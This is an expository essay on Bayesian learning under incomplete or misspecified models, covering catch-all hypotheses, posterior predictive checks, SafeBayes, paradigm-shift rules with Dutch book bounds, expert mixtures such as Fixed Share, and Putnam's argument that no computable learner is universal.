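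In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends the refinement view, a general account of how agents become aware of new possibilities. Suppose someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems. On this view, they already entertain a third option, "other". When they learn about short stories, they split "other" into "stories" and a smaller "other". All awareness growth therefore consists in telling apart possibilities that the agent used to lump together. De Canson argues that orthodox Bayesianism requires the third option anyway, since anyone with a credence in "a novel or poems" must also have one in its negation.

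Critics object that an agent has no principled way to assign a credence to a hypothesis whose content it doesn't know. De Canson replies that an agent can know a good deal about such a hypothesis. If the book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, "other" may be the most likely answer. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may be confident that nobody has yet formulated the true one. Familiar hypotheses can be just as hard to assess, as when a layperson has to choose between two theories of fundamental physics.

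Steele and Stefánsson doubt that "everything else" is well defined for someone who can't say what the full range of possibilities is. They accept that people may entertain such vague hypotheses, but not that rationality requires it, and Romanovskiy also finds no general duty to include one. An agent may also be convinced that its list is complete. De Canson classes this as a failure to recognise which propositions are necessary, a long-standing problem for Bayesians that awareness growth doesn't worsen. But an agent that makes this mistake has no probability set aside for new ideas.

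An agent with a catch-all may still need to revise its prior, because it has to guess what evidence to expect if none of its hypotheses is true, and the credence it reserves may turn out to be too small. Suppose the agent watching the alternating coin had put 1 per cent on a catch-all and assumed that, if the catch-all were true, every sequence of flips would be equally likely. After 100 alternating flips, its credence in the catch-all would be only about 7.5 per cent. If it then thought of alternation and only divided up the catch-all's credence, alternation could get at most 7.5 per cent, despite having predicted every flip. If it went back to its ur-prior instead, it would become almost certain of alternation. The refinement view doesn't forbid going back, since de Canson addresses how to represent awareness growth and treats the norms for changing credences as a separate question.

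### An agent that is unsure of its prior

Schipper considers an agent that has several candidate priors and some confidence in each. It reasons with whichever prior it thinks most probable, as in Ortoleva's model of how people react to surprising news. In a version about the weather, the agent is 90 per cent confident in a prior that gives rain a chance of 1/2 and 10 per cent confident in one that gives it 2/3, so it uses the first. Then it realises for the first time that the day might also be windy.

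Each prior must now assign probabilities to rain with wind, rain without wind, and so on. Reverse Bayesianism fixes the total for rain but not how to divide it. Schipper supposes that the agent considers ten ways of extending the first prior, with that prior's 90 per cent divided equally among them, and only one way of extending the second.

| Prior | Chance of rain | Confidence before | Ways of extending it | Confidence in each |
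|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Second | 2/3 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The agent again picks the most probable candidate, which now comes from the second prior. Its credence in rain rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because it thought about wind. This can happen even if the agent has 99 per cent confidence in the first prior. Split among a hundred extensions, that confidence gives each one 0.0099, which is less than a single candidate from the second prior would have at 0.01. Schipper offers this both as a possible criticism of reverse Bayesianism and as a generalisation of it. The agent follows the rule for each prior and for its confidence in them, yet appears to an outsider to break it. The generalised rule may suit discoveries that make an agent question its whole outlook.

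In the example, though, the possibility of wind isn't evidence against the first prior. The agent rejects that prior only because it divided the prior's support among more versions and then had to choose one. If the agent had averaged all the candidates, weighted by its confidence in each, its credence in rain would have been about 0.52 both before and after it considered wind.

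## When does a surprise justify replacing the model instead of updating it?

An agent can discover that its list of hypotheses is incomplete by thinking of a new one. Otherwise, it can find out only from its data. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no hypothesis in it matches the process that produces the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, treats this as the normal case, since almost no analysis describes that process exactly. As data accumulate, a poor prior matters less, but a misspecified model generally remains just as harmful.

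### How a wrong model leads to certainty

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example. An agent starts with credence 1/2 that a coin lands heads 20 per cent of the time and credence 1/2 that it lands heads 80 per cent of the time. The coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of "80 per cent" by four, and each tail divides them by four. If 100 flips give 55 heads and 45 tails, heads lead by ten and the odds are 4^10, or about a million to one. A fair coin produces a lead of ten or more, for heads or tails, in about 37 per cent of runs of 100 flips. The agent can therefore easily become almost certain of one hypothesis when both are equally wrong.

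More flips don't settle the matter, because the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, and the agent's confidence switches with it. Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, all of such an agent's credence ends up in a particular set of hypotheses. But the set may have several members, and the agent's credences in them may never converge.

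If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the agent does settle on one hypothesis. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, its odds in favour of "80 per cent" over "20 per cent" are about 10^120 to one. It will pay 80 cents for a bet that pays $1 on heads, and lose 20 cents on average each time. It favours "80 per cent" only because "20 per cent" is even further from the truth. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each outcome, one divides its true probability by its probability under the hypothesis and takes the logarithm, then averages the results using the true probabilities. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.15 bits per flip for "80 per cent" and 0.55 for "20 per cent". *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that, for a very broad class of models, an agent's credence gathers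 around the hypotheses with the smallest divergence.

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) points out that the hypothesis closest to the truth may still give the wrong values for the quantities a scientist cares about, and may not even make the best predictions. The agent can't detect this itself, because it is certain that one of its hypotheses is true. It is therefore also certain that it will find the true one, and it gives zero probability to any data that would prevent this. Gelman and Shalizi compare the statistician who uses such an agent to an employer who can't fully rely on an employee. The statistician knows that the model is false, and so has to check the agent's results by some means other than conditionalization.

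### Checks from outside the model

The simplest check is whether the agent is calibrated. The agent that predicts heads with 80 per cent confidence fails, because it is right only 60 per cent of the time. But the agent that watched an alternating coin would pass, because it expected half the flips to land heads and half did. To catch its mistake, someone would have to check the flips that followed heads separately from those that followed tails.

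Another check is to keep a running score of the agent's predictions, each made before the outcome is known. A common penalty is the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. If the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, an agent that gives heads a probability of 80 per cent averages 0.72 bits per flip. If the coin lands heads only 60 per cent of the time, the same agent averages 1.12 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit it would get by always saying 50 per cent. This check also misses the alternation, unless someone compares the agent with a rival that predicts the opposite of the last flip.

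Gelman and Shalizi recommend posterior predictive checks. The statistician fits the model to the data y, uses the fitted model to simulate many new data sets of the same size, and asks whether the real data look like the simulated ones. The comparison can use a graph or a number T that summarises some feature of the data. If y_rep is a simulated data set and large values of T indicate a poor fit, the result is the probability

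Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y)

A very low value means that the fitted model would rarely produce data as extreme as the real data. For 100 alternating flips, whether the value is low depends on the choice of T.

| Feature of the 100 flips | Typical value under the fitted model | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 50 | 50 |
| Total log score, in bits | about 100 | about 100 |
| Changes between heads and tails | about 50 | 99 |

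The fitted model gives 99 changes a probability below 1 in 10^29, yet it passes the checks on the other two features. So passing a check is good evidence for a model only if the model would probably have failed if it were wrong. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls such a check severe. Statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive checks are sensitive enough, partly because these checks test the model on the same data used to fit it.

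A check of this kind can provide evidence against a model even when nobody has a better one. Gelman and Shalizi give the example of Newtonian physics at the start of the twentieth century. The orbit of Mercury and the photoelectric effect, among other problems, showed that something was wrong before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics. By contrast, an agent that only compares the probabilities of its hypotheses can't lower one probability without raising another.

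Gelman and Shalizi also describe how Gelman and colleagues modelled the effect of income on voting in the United States. Their first model let some states be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong, so they let the effect vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election the new model also failed, especially for different ethnic groups, and they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

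A failed check isn't enough to justify replacing a model, because with enough data a statistician could reject any model now used in social science. Gelman and Shalizi ask how a model fails and whether the failure undermines the conclusions they need from it. The voting model had to change because it hid a pattern the researchers were studying. In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman admits that this philosophy of statistics is underdeveloped. In particular, it leaves much to the judgement of the person checking the model, and an agent working alone would have to supply that judgement itself.

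### An experiment with a slightly wrong model

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) tested whether a small error in a model does only a little harm. They used linear regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome from several inputs. In their simulations, the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of four inputs, plus random noise. The Bayesian agent had 50 inputs to choose from and did not know how many mattered, so it spread its credence over models that used none of them, the first one, the first two, and so on.

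All these models assumed that the amount of noise was the same for every data point. This was true in the control version, where the noise had a variance of 1/40. In the other version, each point had a 50% chance of being "easy", with every input and the outcome exactly zero. The remaining points had noise with a variance of 1/20, which kept the average at 1/40. The model was now wrong about the noise, but it still contained the correct formula for predicting the outcome, and the easy points fitted that formula perfectly.

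Grünwald and van Ommen averaged their results over 30 runs. In the control version, the agent predicted well and found the right number of inputs. In the other version, it put its credence in increasingly complicated models as data came in. Until it had seen about 100 data points, its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis available to it. It was also overconfident, since its errors were larger than it predicted. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 inputs to choose from than with 50. In the control version, the extra inputs made no difference. The results suggest that with infinitely many inputs the agent might never recover, though the experiment can't prove this.

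The agent went wrong because averaging many complicated hypotheses made its log score too good. The hypotheses agreed at zero and disagreed elsewhere, so their average prediction was very confident at zero. It was more confident there than any single hypothesis could be, since each one assumed constant noise. Half the data were at zero, and the agent's log scores on them were good enough for it to beat the best hypothesis in its model overall, even though it predicted the other half poorly.

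If the model and prior are right, the data come from a hypothesis drawn at random from the prior, and the chance that the agent's total log score beats that hypothesis's score by K or more is at most e^(−K), using natural logarithms. In one run, the agent was ahead by more than 30 after about 90 points, which would have a probability below one in ten trillion if the model and prior were right. An agent that checked only for unusually bad scores would have missed this warning.

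### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair leaves the hypotheses alone and changes the update rule. Conditionalization multiplies the credence in each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The new rule first raises that probability to a power η, called the learning rate:

new credence in H ∝ old credence in H × (probability of the data given H)^η

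With η = 1 this is conditionalization, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. In the example of the fair coin that landed heads 55 times, a learning rate of 0.1 would give the agent odds of four to one instead of a million to one.

The right learning rate depends on how the model is wrong, which the agent doesn't know, so Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm estimates the rate from the data. It tries a series of rates from 1 down to 1/256. For each rate, it goes through the data in order and, before each point, computes the credences that rate would give the hypotheses based on the earlier points. It then calculates each hypothesis's log loss in predicting the next point and averages these losses, weighted by the credences. It chooses the rate with the lowest total loss. Because it scores each hypothesis separately, it gives no credit for the kind of averaging across predictions that misled the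 standard agent.

Grünwald and van Ommen treated the learning rate as one more unknown and tried to infer it in the ordinary Bayesian way. This failed because the ordinary log score favours rates close to 1, where the trouble occurs. At least in this case, an agent couldn't use its usual method to discover that it needed a different one.

SafeBayes did much better than conditionalization when the model was wrong, and slightly worse in the control version. With the wrong model, it needed about twice as many points as in the control version to reach a given accuracy, as expected when half the points carry little information. In a related experiment, where the true curve was a flat line, it chose a learning rate η of about 0.4 after 100 points. The method works because, below a certain rate, slower learning is mathematically equivalent to conditionalizing with a different model that does contain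 the truth, but learning takes longer, roughly in proportion to 1/η.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their test case "evilly chosen", but the problem also occurs outside simulations. They cite a study by de Heide in which SafeBayes clearly outperformed the standard method on daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and on air pollution in London. They also say in their supplementary material that SafeBayes, which adjusts the learning rate, can't solve some problems with misspecified models. The alternating coin is a simple example. Slower learning helps an agent find a good hypothesis it already has, but the agent watching that coin doesn't have one.

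Statisticians have since proposed several other ways to set the learning rate. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) reports a comparison by Wu and Martin in which none of them handled severe misspecification in every case. Jewson instead describes replacing the probability of the data with another measure of how well a hypothesis fits, such as one that a few extreme observations can't dominate. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) offers a way to test whether the standard analysis is adequate without having to tune a learning rate.

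### Changing a prior after seeing the data

An agent that changes its model or its learning rate in response to the data is deciding how to interpret evidence it has already seen. Statisticians have long argued about whether a Bayesian may change a prior in this way, and Mayo's *Can You Change Your Bayesian Prior?* collects some of their answers. Stephen Senn thinks that no possible result should make a Bayesian want to change a prior, because a prior that some result would make them change was already wrong, even if that result never occurs. I. J. Good recommended imagining every possible result in advance and choosing a prior that would be acceptable under all of them, though he accepted that a statistician might still have to change it later. Dennis Lindley was willing to modify any prior that led to an unacceptable conclusion.

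Henry Kyburg objected to subjective priors for nearly the opposite reason. He argued that a person's prior can't be mistaken unless they make a logical error, so no criticism or evidence can correct it. Gelman and Shalizi avoid this problem by treating the prior as one of the model's assumptions, which can fail a check against the data like any other. On their view, a prior needn't express anyone's beliefs. Most statisticians are sure that their models are false, so their real credence in the whole set of hypotheses is 0, but the prior assigns it a probability of 1.

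The most serious worry is cheating. David Cox saw nothing inherently inconsistent in changing a prior after seeing data, but warned that people can make even very surprising effects seem plausible afterwards. Mayo asks what would stop someone from adjusting the prior until they got the answer they wanted. A commenter replied that people can also revise the premises of a deductive argument, and nobody thinks they have given up logic. Mayo answered that a circular argument is also logically valid, but gives no reason to believe its conclusion.

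Senn's demand is too strict for an agent that can't foresee every pattern it might meet. But the commenter's analogy shows at most that a change can be legitimate, and doesn't help distinguish a legitimate change from a convenient one. Mayo points out that frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would lead to error, have to allow for any choices they make after seeing the data. She thinks Bayesians need some principle for this too. The agent could decide in advance how surprised it must be before it may change its prior.

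### A threshold for surprise

Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposes a rule of this kind, called the Hypothesis Testing model. Like Schipper's agent, this one reasons with whichever candidate prior it has most credence in. Its credences in the candidates form a "prior over priors", and it also has a threshold ε. When it learns E, it does one of two things:

- If its current prior gave E a probability above ε, it conditionalizes as usual.
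- Otherwise, it multiplies its credence in each candidate by the probability that the candidate gave to E. It adopts the candidate with the highest result and conditionalizes that one on E.

Suppose an agent gives 0.99 credence to a prior on which a coin is fair and 0.01 to one on which it lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The agent's threshold is 0.05.

| Evidence | Probability if fair | Result for "fair" | Result for "90 per cent" | What the agent does |
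|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads in a row | 0.0625 | not needed | not needed | Conditionalizes |
| 5 heads in a row | 0.0313 | 0.0309 | 0.0059 | Reconsiders, keeps "fair" |
| 10 heads in a row | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0035 | Reconsiders, adopts "90 per cent" |

After a surprise, this agent reconsiders its prior, but it switches to another prior only if that prior explains the surprise well enough to make up for being less plausible beforehand. When the agent switches, its probability for heads on the next flip jumps from 0.5 to 0.9. An agent that averaged the two priors would change its probability more gradually.

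The rule also covers events the agent had ruled out, where conditionalization is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2022) gives the example of an agent whose current prior makes it certain that a coin will land heads or tails. The agent has a credence of 1/2 in that prior, 1/3 in a second and 1/6 in a third. On the second prior, the coin lands on its edge, with a 1/8 chance of landing on a worn part. On the third, it lands on one of two marked spots. If the agent learns only that the coin landed on neither face, it adopts the second prior. If it learns that the coin landed either on the worn part or on a marked spot, the second prior gets 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24 and the third gets 1/6, so it adopts the third.

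Weinstein objects that Ortoleva's theory permits almost any revision. Ortoleva shows that any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if it followed the rule with some threshold and some prior over priors. But the conditions only require the threshold to be below 1, so nearly everything could count as a surprise. They also restrict the prior over priors so little that one can choose it to fit practically any changes of belief. The only restriction left is that the agent doesn't change its mind on learning something it was already certain of.

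This is a good objection to using the theory as a test of whether an agent is reasonable. It has less force against an agent that writes down its threshold and candidates beforehand and keeps to them, since that agent is no longer free to revise as it likes. But such an agent can choose only among candidates it has already thought of. Its threshold is also a problem, because any particular sequence of five fair coin flips has a probability of 1/32, so an agent that conditions on the exact sequence is "surprised" by every one.

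### The most that a shift can lose

Weinstein takes a different approach, and asks how much an agent can lose by being inconsistent. He calls a point at which an agent changes its beliefs in some way other than conditionalization a paradigm shift. He proves a limit on how much a Dutch book can take from an agent that might have one. Let α be the probability, by the agent's initial credences, that it will ever have a paradigm shift. Let B be the most that all its bets after a shift could win or lose in total, however events turn out. Then

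guaranteed loss ≤ α × B

The proof uses the agent's initial credences to calculate the expected value of every bet. The first case is a bet that the agent accepts before any shift. The agent accepts it because the bet's expected value is at least zero by the agent's credences at the time. Those credences are its initial ones conditional on what it has seen, since it has only conditionalized up to then. If events had gone differently, nobody would have offered the bet, so it would have paid nothing. The bet's expected value is therefore also at least zero by the initial credences.

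Bets that the agent accepts after a shift pay nothing unless a shift happens, which has probability α. If one happens, those bets lose at most B in total, so their expected value under the initial credences is at least −αB. The expected value of the whole Dutch book, combining both groups of bets, is also at least −αB. But a book that guarantees a loss of L has an expected value of at most −L, so L can't be more than αB.

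For example, if an agent thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of ever shifting, and limits its total wins or losses on bets after a shift to $100, nobody can be sure of taking more than $5 from it. A bookmaker can get close to this limit if the shift completely reverses the agent's opinion, as when the agent is at first almost certain that X will be true if a shift happens, but after the shift is almost certain that X is false.

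| | No shift | Shift, X true | Shift, X false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's initial credence | 95% | 5% | almost 0% |
| Bet accepted at the start | −$5 | +$95 | −$5 |
| Bet accepted after a shift | none | −$100 | almost $0 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Most changes of mind are less extreme, so the loss is smaller. In the icy road example, the agent gave ice a probability of 1/5 and could lose 60 cents on the bet it made after seeing ice. The limit was therefore 12 cents, and the bookmaker made 2 cents.

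A Dutch book of this kind requires both a bet made after a shift and an earlier bet whose payoff depends on what happens after the shift. An agent can therefore also protect itself by limiting the earlier bets, and Weinstein proves a matching limit for them. He thinks the later bets are easier to control, because an agent knows when it has had a shift but may not see one coming. An agent that made none of these risky earlier bets would make the same choices as some agent that always conditionalized. The conditionalizing agent's prior would have to include every model the first agent might ever adopt, whereas the first agent could start with a simple model and think of the others only if it needed them.

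### Testing many patterns

The limit is useful only if α is small, and an agent can easily think α is smaller than it is. Suppose it checks for 20 independent patterns, each with a 5 per cent chance of appearing if its model is right, and shifts if it finds any of them. The chance that it shifts when the model is right is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. An agent that looked through the data before choosing which patterns counted as odd could do even worse. Every sequence of 100 flips is extremely improbable, so it might find a reason to shift in all of them. Then α would be 1, and the limit on its guaranteed loss would be the full $100. The agent might never realise this, because it sees only one sequence and doesn't know how it would have reacted to the others.

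Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. The usual solution is to fix the tests in advance, but the agent can't list every pattern that might one day persuade it. Weinstein's solution, an "α-rejection plan", lets it add tests as it goes. Whenever the agent begins to suspect a pattern, it decides exactly which future observations would make it shift, and uses its existing model to calculate their probability given what it has seen so far. It may shift only in ways it has planned, and the probabilities for all its tests may never add up to more than α.

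Suppose an agent believes a coin is fair and budgets a 5 per cent chance of replacing that model if it is correct. After seeing the first 20 flips alternate, the agent decides to replace the model if the next ten also alternate. Under the model, this has a probability of 1/1,024, so the plan uses about 0.1 percentage points of the budget. If the pattern breaks, the agent keeps its model but doesn't get the 0.1 points back. It can still make 50 more plans of the same size, for patterns it hasn't thought of yet.

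This works because the probability that the agent ever shifts is at most its expected total spending. That expected total is the sum, over every point at which the agent might make a plan, of the probability of reaching the point multiplied by the amount it would spend there. It can't exceed α, because the agent never spends more than α, whatever happens. The agent can check its spending against the data it actually sees, without working out what it would have done in every other case. But the bound holds only if it would have kept to its budget in those cases too.

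The plan also partly answers Cox and Mayo. The 20 flips that suggested the pattern don't count as evidence for the shift, because the agent needs ten new flips that are unlikely under its model. Someone who wanted a particular conclusion could still choose which patterns to test, but couldn't use the data that suggested a pattern as evidence for it.

### Choosing the budget and the new model

Weinstein's theorem doesn't determine how large α should be. A small α protects the agent from a bookmaker but can make it slower to give up a bad model. Suppose the agent is losing $1 a flip by betting on tails, and begins to suspect that the coin has two heads. It limits its bets after a shift to $100. If it plans to shift after five more heads, a fair coin would trigger the shift with probability 1/32, and the sure loss a bookmaker could impose is at most about $3.13. If it waits for ten more heads,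 that limit falls to about 10 cents. But if the coin does have two heads, the longer wait loses the agent another $5, whether or not there is a bookmaker. The agent should therefore choose a larger α if a false model is a greater threat to it than a bookmaker.

The theorem also doesn't show whether the new model is any good. After a long run of heads, an agent might replace its fair-coin model with one that predicts the next 100 flips will all be tails. With the same α and the same stakes, the limit on its guaranteed loss would be $5, the same as if it had correctly concluded that the coin had two heads. It could still lose the whole $100 on its new bets, because a Dutch book counts only losses that are certain in advance.

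To check whether the new model is better, the agent has to compare the two models' predictions on data it used neither to think of the new model nor to plan the shift. It can keep the old model and go back to it if the new one does worse. Going back is another paradigm shift, but it doesn't raise the $5 limit. It can happen only after a first shift, so α already includes it, as long as the agent keeps all its bets after the first shift within the same $100.

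## Can an agent avoid the choice by weighing several procedures at once?

An agent could start with every model it might ever want, rather than only keeping its old model in reserve while it tries a new one. It could give each model some credence and shift its confidence among them by conditionalization. Some Bayesians conclude that a good enough prior never needs replacing.

They argue that a prior sets the probability of the next event and also determines how the agent learns. The agent that was certain its coin was fair and the agent that treated all biases as equally likely both began by giving heads a probability of 1/2, but only the second learned from a run of heads. Neither changed its prior. They had assigned different probabilities to whole sequences from the start, and those probabilities determined how each would respond to any run of flips. If a prior covers whole sequences of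 observations, it already contains the agent's way of learning, and any later improvement in that way of learning is a response to evidence. This also describes an agent that rewrites its own code after certain observations.

### Finding a prior after the fact

A theorem that Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 seems to support this view. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, explains and extends it. The theorem gives the conditions under which one can represent a change of credences as conditionalization in a larger set of possibilities, even if the agent can't name anything it learned. If P stands for the old credences and P′ for the new ones, there must be some number B such that, for every possibility ω,

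P′(ω) ≤ B × P(ω)

When the number of possibilities is finite, this means only that no credence may rise from zero.

Suppose an agent raises its credence in rain from 0.2 to 0.4 for no reason. The condition holds with B = 2. To represent the change, we invent a proposition E, give it a credence of 1/B = 1/2, and divide the old credences between E and not-E.

| | E true | E false | Old credence |
|---|---|---|---|
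| Rain | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Dry | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Conditionalizing on E gives rain a credence of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, as required. The same method works for any change that meets the condition. The "E true" column contains the new credences divided by B, and the next column contains what remains of the old credences after subtracting those entries.

But the agent never learned E. Huttegger allows that such propositions may be "mere mathematical artifacts". Constructing E also requires the new credences, so the agent can't use E to choose them. If it had lowered its credence in rain to 0.1 instead, a different E would have represented that change equally well.

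Huttegger proves a stricter condition for an agent that might end up with any of several new sets of credences. One can represent all the possible changes together only if the old credences are a weighted average of the possible new ones. The plan that lost 2 cents on the icy road fails this test. The agent gave "icy, bus late" and "icy, bus on time" a credence of 0.1 each, and planned to move to 0.6 and 0.4 if it saw ice and to zero for both otherwise. Any weighted average of these new credences keeps the two in a ratio of 6 to 4, but the old credences were equal. The move to 0.6 and 0.4 does meet Diaconis and Zabell's condition when considered by itself.

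Huttegger regards the stricter test as necessary but not sufficient for rational learning. An agent could pass it by tossing a coin and moving its credence in rain from 0.2 to either 0 or 0.4 depending on the result, even though the toss is not evidence about the weather.

### Listing the alternatives beforehand

For guidance, the agent has to list the alternatives before it sees the data. Each item on the list can be any predictor, meaning a rule that takes the outcomes so far and gives a probability for the next one. One predictor might be a Bayesian model, another a weather service. The agent gives predictor i a starting weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses the weighted average of their probabilities. If pᵢ(x) is the probability that predictor i gives to a whole sequence x, the mixture gives it

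mix(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + …

After each outcome, the agent updates the weights by conditionalization, with predictors in place of hypotheses.

None of the terms in the sum is negative, so mix(x) is at least wᵢpᵢ(x). Taking logarithms to base 2 gives a limit on the mixture's loss, which is its total log score in bits:

loss of mixture ≤ loss of predictor i + log₂(1/wᵢ)

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) gives this proof and notes that the limit holds on every sequence. It holds even if none of the predictors is true.

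The alternating coin shows how little weight a predictor needs. Suppose an agent gives almost all its weight to the predictor that treats every bias as equally likely. It gives a weight of one in a trillion to a predictor that assigns even odds to the first flip and then predicts with certainty that each flip will be the opposite of the last.

| Alternating flips so far | Credence in alternation | Probability that the next flip alternates |
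|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0002% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.24% | 50% |
| 38 | 41% | 70% |
| 39 | 58% | 78% |
| 50 | 99.97% | 99.98% |

The alternation predictor's weight overtakes the other predictor's at the 39th flip. With a starting weight a million times larger, it would have done so at the 20th. After 1,000 alternating flips, the mixture has lost about 41 bits, 40 because of alternation's low starting weight and 1 on the first flip. The other predictor alone would have lost about 1,005. The earlier coin-watcher reached the same position by adopting a new ur-prior after 100 flips, but nobody can accuse this agent of choosing its standards to suit the data.

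### Competing with the best expert

Computer scientists study mixtures of this kind under the name "prediction with expert advice". They call the predictors experts, and measure an agent's regret, which is its total penalty minus that of the expert it is being compared with. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, state the standard result for a broad class of penalties. The agent multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × penalty) after each round, where η depends on the kind of penalty. Its regret relative to expert i is then at most

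(1/η) × ln(1/wᵢ)

For the log score in natural logarithms, η is 1, which gives the limit above. For the squared distance between a probability and the truth, η is 1/2. So if an agent starts with equal weights on 1,000 weather forecasters, its total penalty will exceed the best forecaster's by at most 2 × ln 1,000, or about 14, whatever the weather. Over 10,000 days, that is at most about 0.0014 a day.

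The guarantee only limits how much worse the agent does than the best procedure on its list, so the agent can still predict poorly if every procedure on the list is poor. In the earlier example of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, an agent divided its credence equally between "20 per cent" and "80 per cent". Its total loss can never exceed that of the better option by more than 1 bit, but over 1,000 flips it loses about 150 bits more than a predictor that gives heads a probability of 60 per cent.

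### When the best procedure changes

An ordinary mixture also can't do better than the expert with the best total score. That is a poor standard if different experts are best at different times. In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008), two predictors predicted the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. One used only the previous character, and the other used the previous two. The simpler predictor did better for about the first 100,000 characters, because it had less to learn, and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. The more complex one did better from then on. But a mixture weights experts by their total scores, so its predictions stayed close to the simpler predictor's until the other's total caught up, at about 310,000 characters.

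An agent can avoid most of this delay by spreading its prior over sequences of experts, such as "use the simple one for 100,000 characters, then the complex one". Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's Fixed Share algorithm does so without listing every sequence. After each outcome, the agent updates the weights as usual, then takes a small fraction α of each expert's weight and shares the total equally among all the experts. An expert that has done badly therefore always keeps enough weight to recover. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, prove a version of Herbster and Warmuth's limit. With k experts and t outcomes, compared with the best way of dividing the outcomes into m blocks and using one expert for each, the regret is at most

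m ln k + (t − 1) × [−α* ln α − (1 − α*) ln(1 − α)]

where α* = (m − 1)/(t − 1) is how often that best division switches.

Suppose a coin behaves like a fair one for 500 flips, then alternates for 501. An ordinary mixture would permanently rule out strict alternation the first time the coin showed the same face twice in a row, and would lose more than 1,000 bits in total. Fixed Share with α = 1/1,000 loses at most about 13 bits more than an agent that knew when to switch, for a total below 520. That limit depends on α, and rises to about 157 bits when α = 1/10.

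Van Erven and colleagues' own method, the switch distribution, makes switches less likely as data accumulate and assigns some probability to never switching again. Its regret relative to any strategy that switches a fixed number of times therefore stops growing. On the novel, its predictions began to resemble the more complex predictor's almost as soon as that predictor became the better one. Van Erven and colleagues also prove that, under broad conditions, the method finds the true model if that model is on the list. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), it also predicts almost as well as possible, to within a factor of order log log n for n data points.

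The switch distribution is itself a Bayesian mixture with an unusual prior, but an agent with the ordinary mixture could not have reached it by updating. Before reading the novel, that agent would have given a probability of at most 2^(−40,000) to the switch distribution beating it by 40,000 bits, so by its own prior it had no reason to replace that prior. Van Erven and colleagues described the problem to some subjective Bayesians, who answered that the models and priors were at fault and that one should look for better ones. Van Erven and colleagues reply that correct priors may be impossible to find in practice, so it makes sense to get the best predictions from imperfect models. Both responses change the prior for a reason that doesn't come from the old prior.

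### Why no list is complete

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued, against Carnap's inductive methods, that no usable procedure can remedy this by putting every possible predictor on the list. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence whose pattern the predictor never learns. Before each flip, the program computes the predictor's probability for heads, then makes the flip tails if that probability is above 1/2 and heads otherwise. The predictor never gives the actual outcome a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least 1 bit on every flip.

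For the agent that treats every bias as equally likely, the recipe produces the familiar alternating sequence. The agent's probability for heads starts at 1/2, so the first flip is heads. The probability then rises to 2/3, so the next flip is tails. That returns it to 1/2, so the next flip is heads, and the coin alternates forever. Adding alternation to the agent's list creates a new predictor, but this one has trouble with a sequence that starts heads, tails, tails, heads, heads and then strictly alternates. The repeated tails eliminate the strict alternation predictor, leaving the agent with only its original predictor, which can't learn to alternate.

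Putnam thought that scientists escape the problem because they test hypotheses as people propose them. Someone who always accepts the earliest proposal that fits the data will eventually settle on a true computable hypothesis if anyone proposes one. Sterkenburg answers in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that this method relies on an outside source for its hypotheses. If that source is a computer program, Putnam's argument applies to the program and the method together. If it is something else, a Bayesian could use it too. For every computable pattern, there is a computable mixture that learns it, but no computable mixture learns them all.

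Solomonoff's prior, which gives some weight to every computable theory, avoids Putnam's argument only because no computer can run it. A program that tried to list all the computable predictors would have to leave out every program that runs forever without producing a prediction, and no general method can identify those. Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's idea rigorous by allowing such programs on the list. A computer can then estimate the mixture's probability for a whole sequence, and the estimate rises towards the true value the longer the computer runs. But a prediction is one of these probabilities divided by another, so an estimated prediction can be too high or too low, and the agent never knows by how much.

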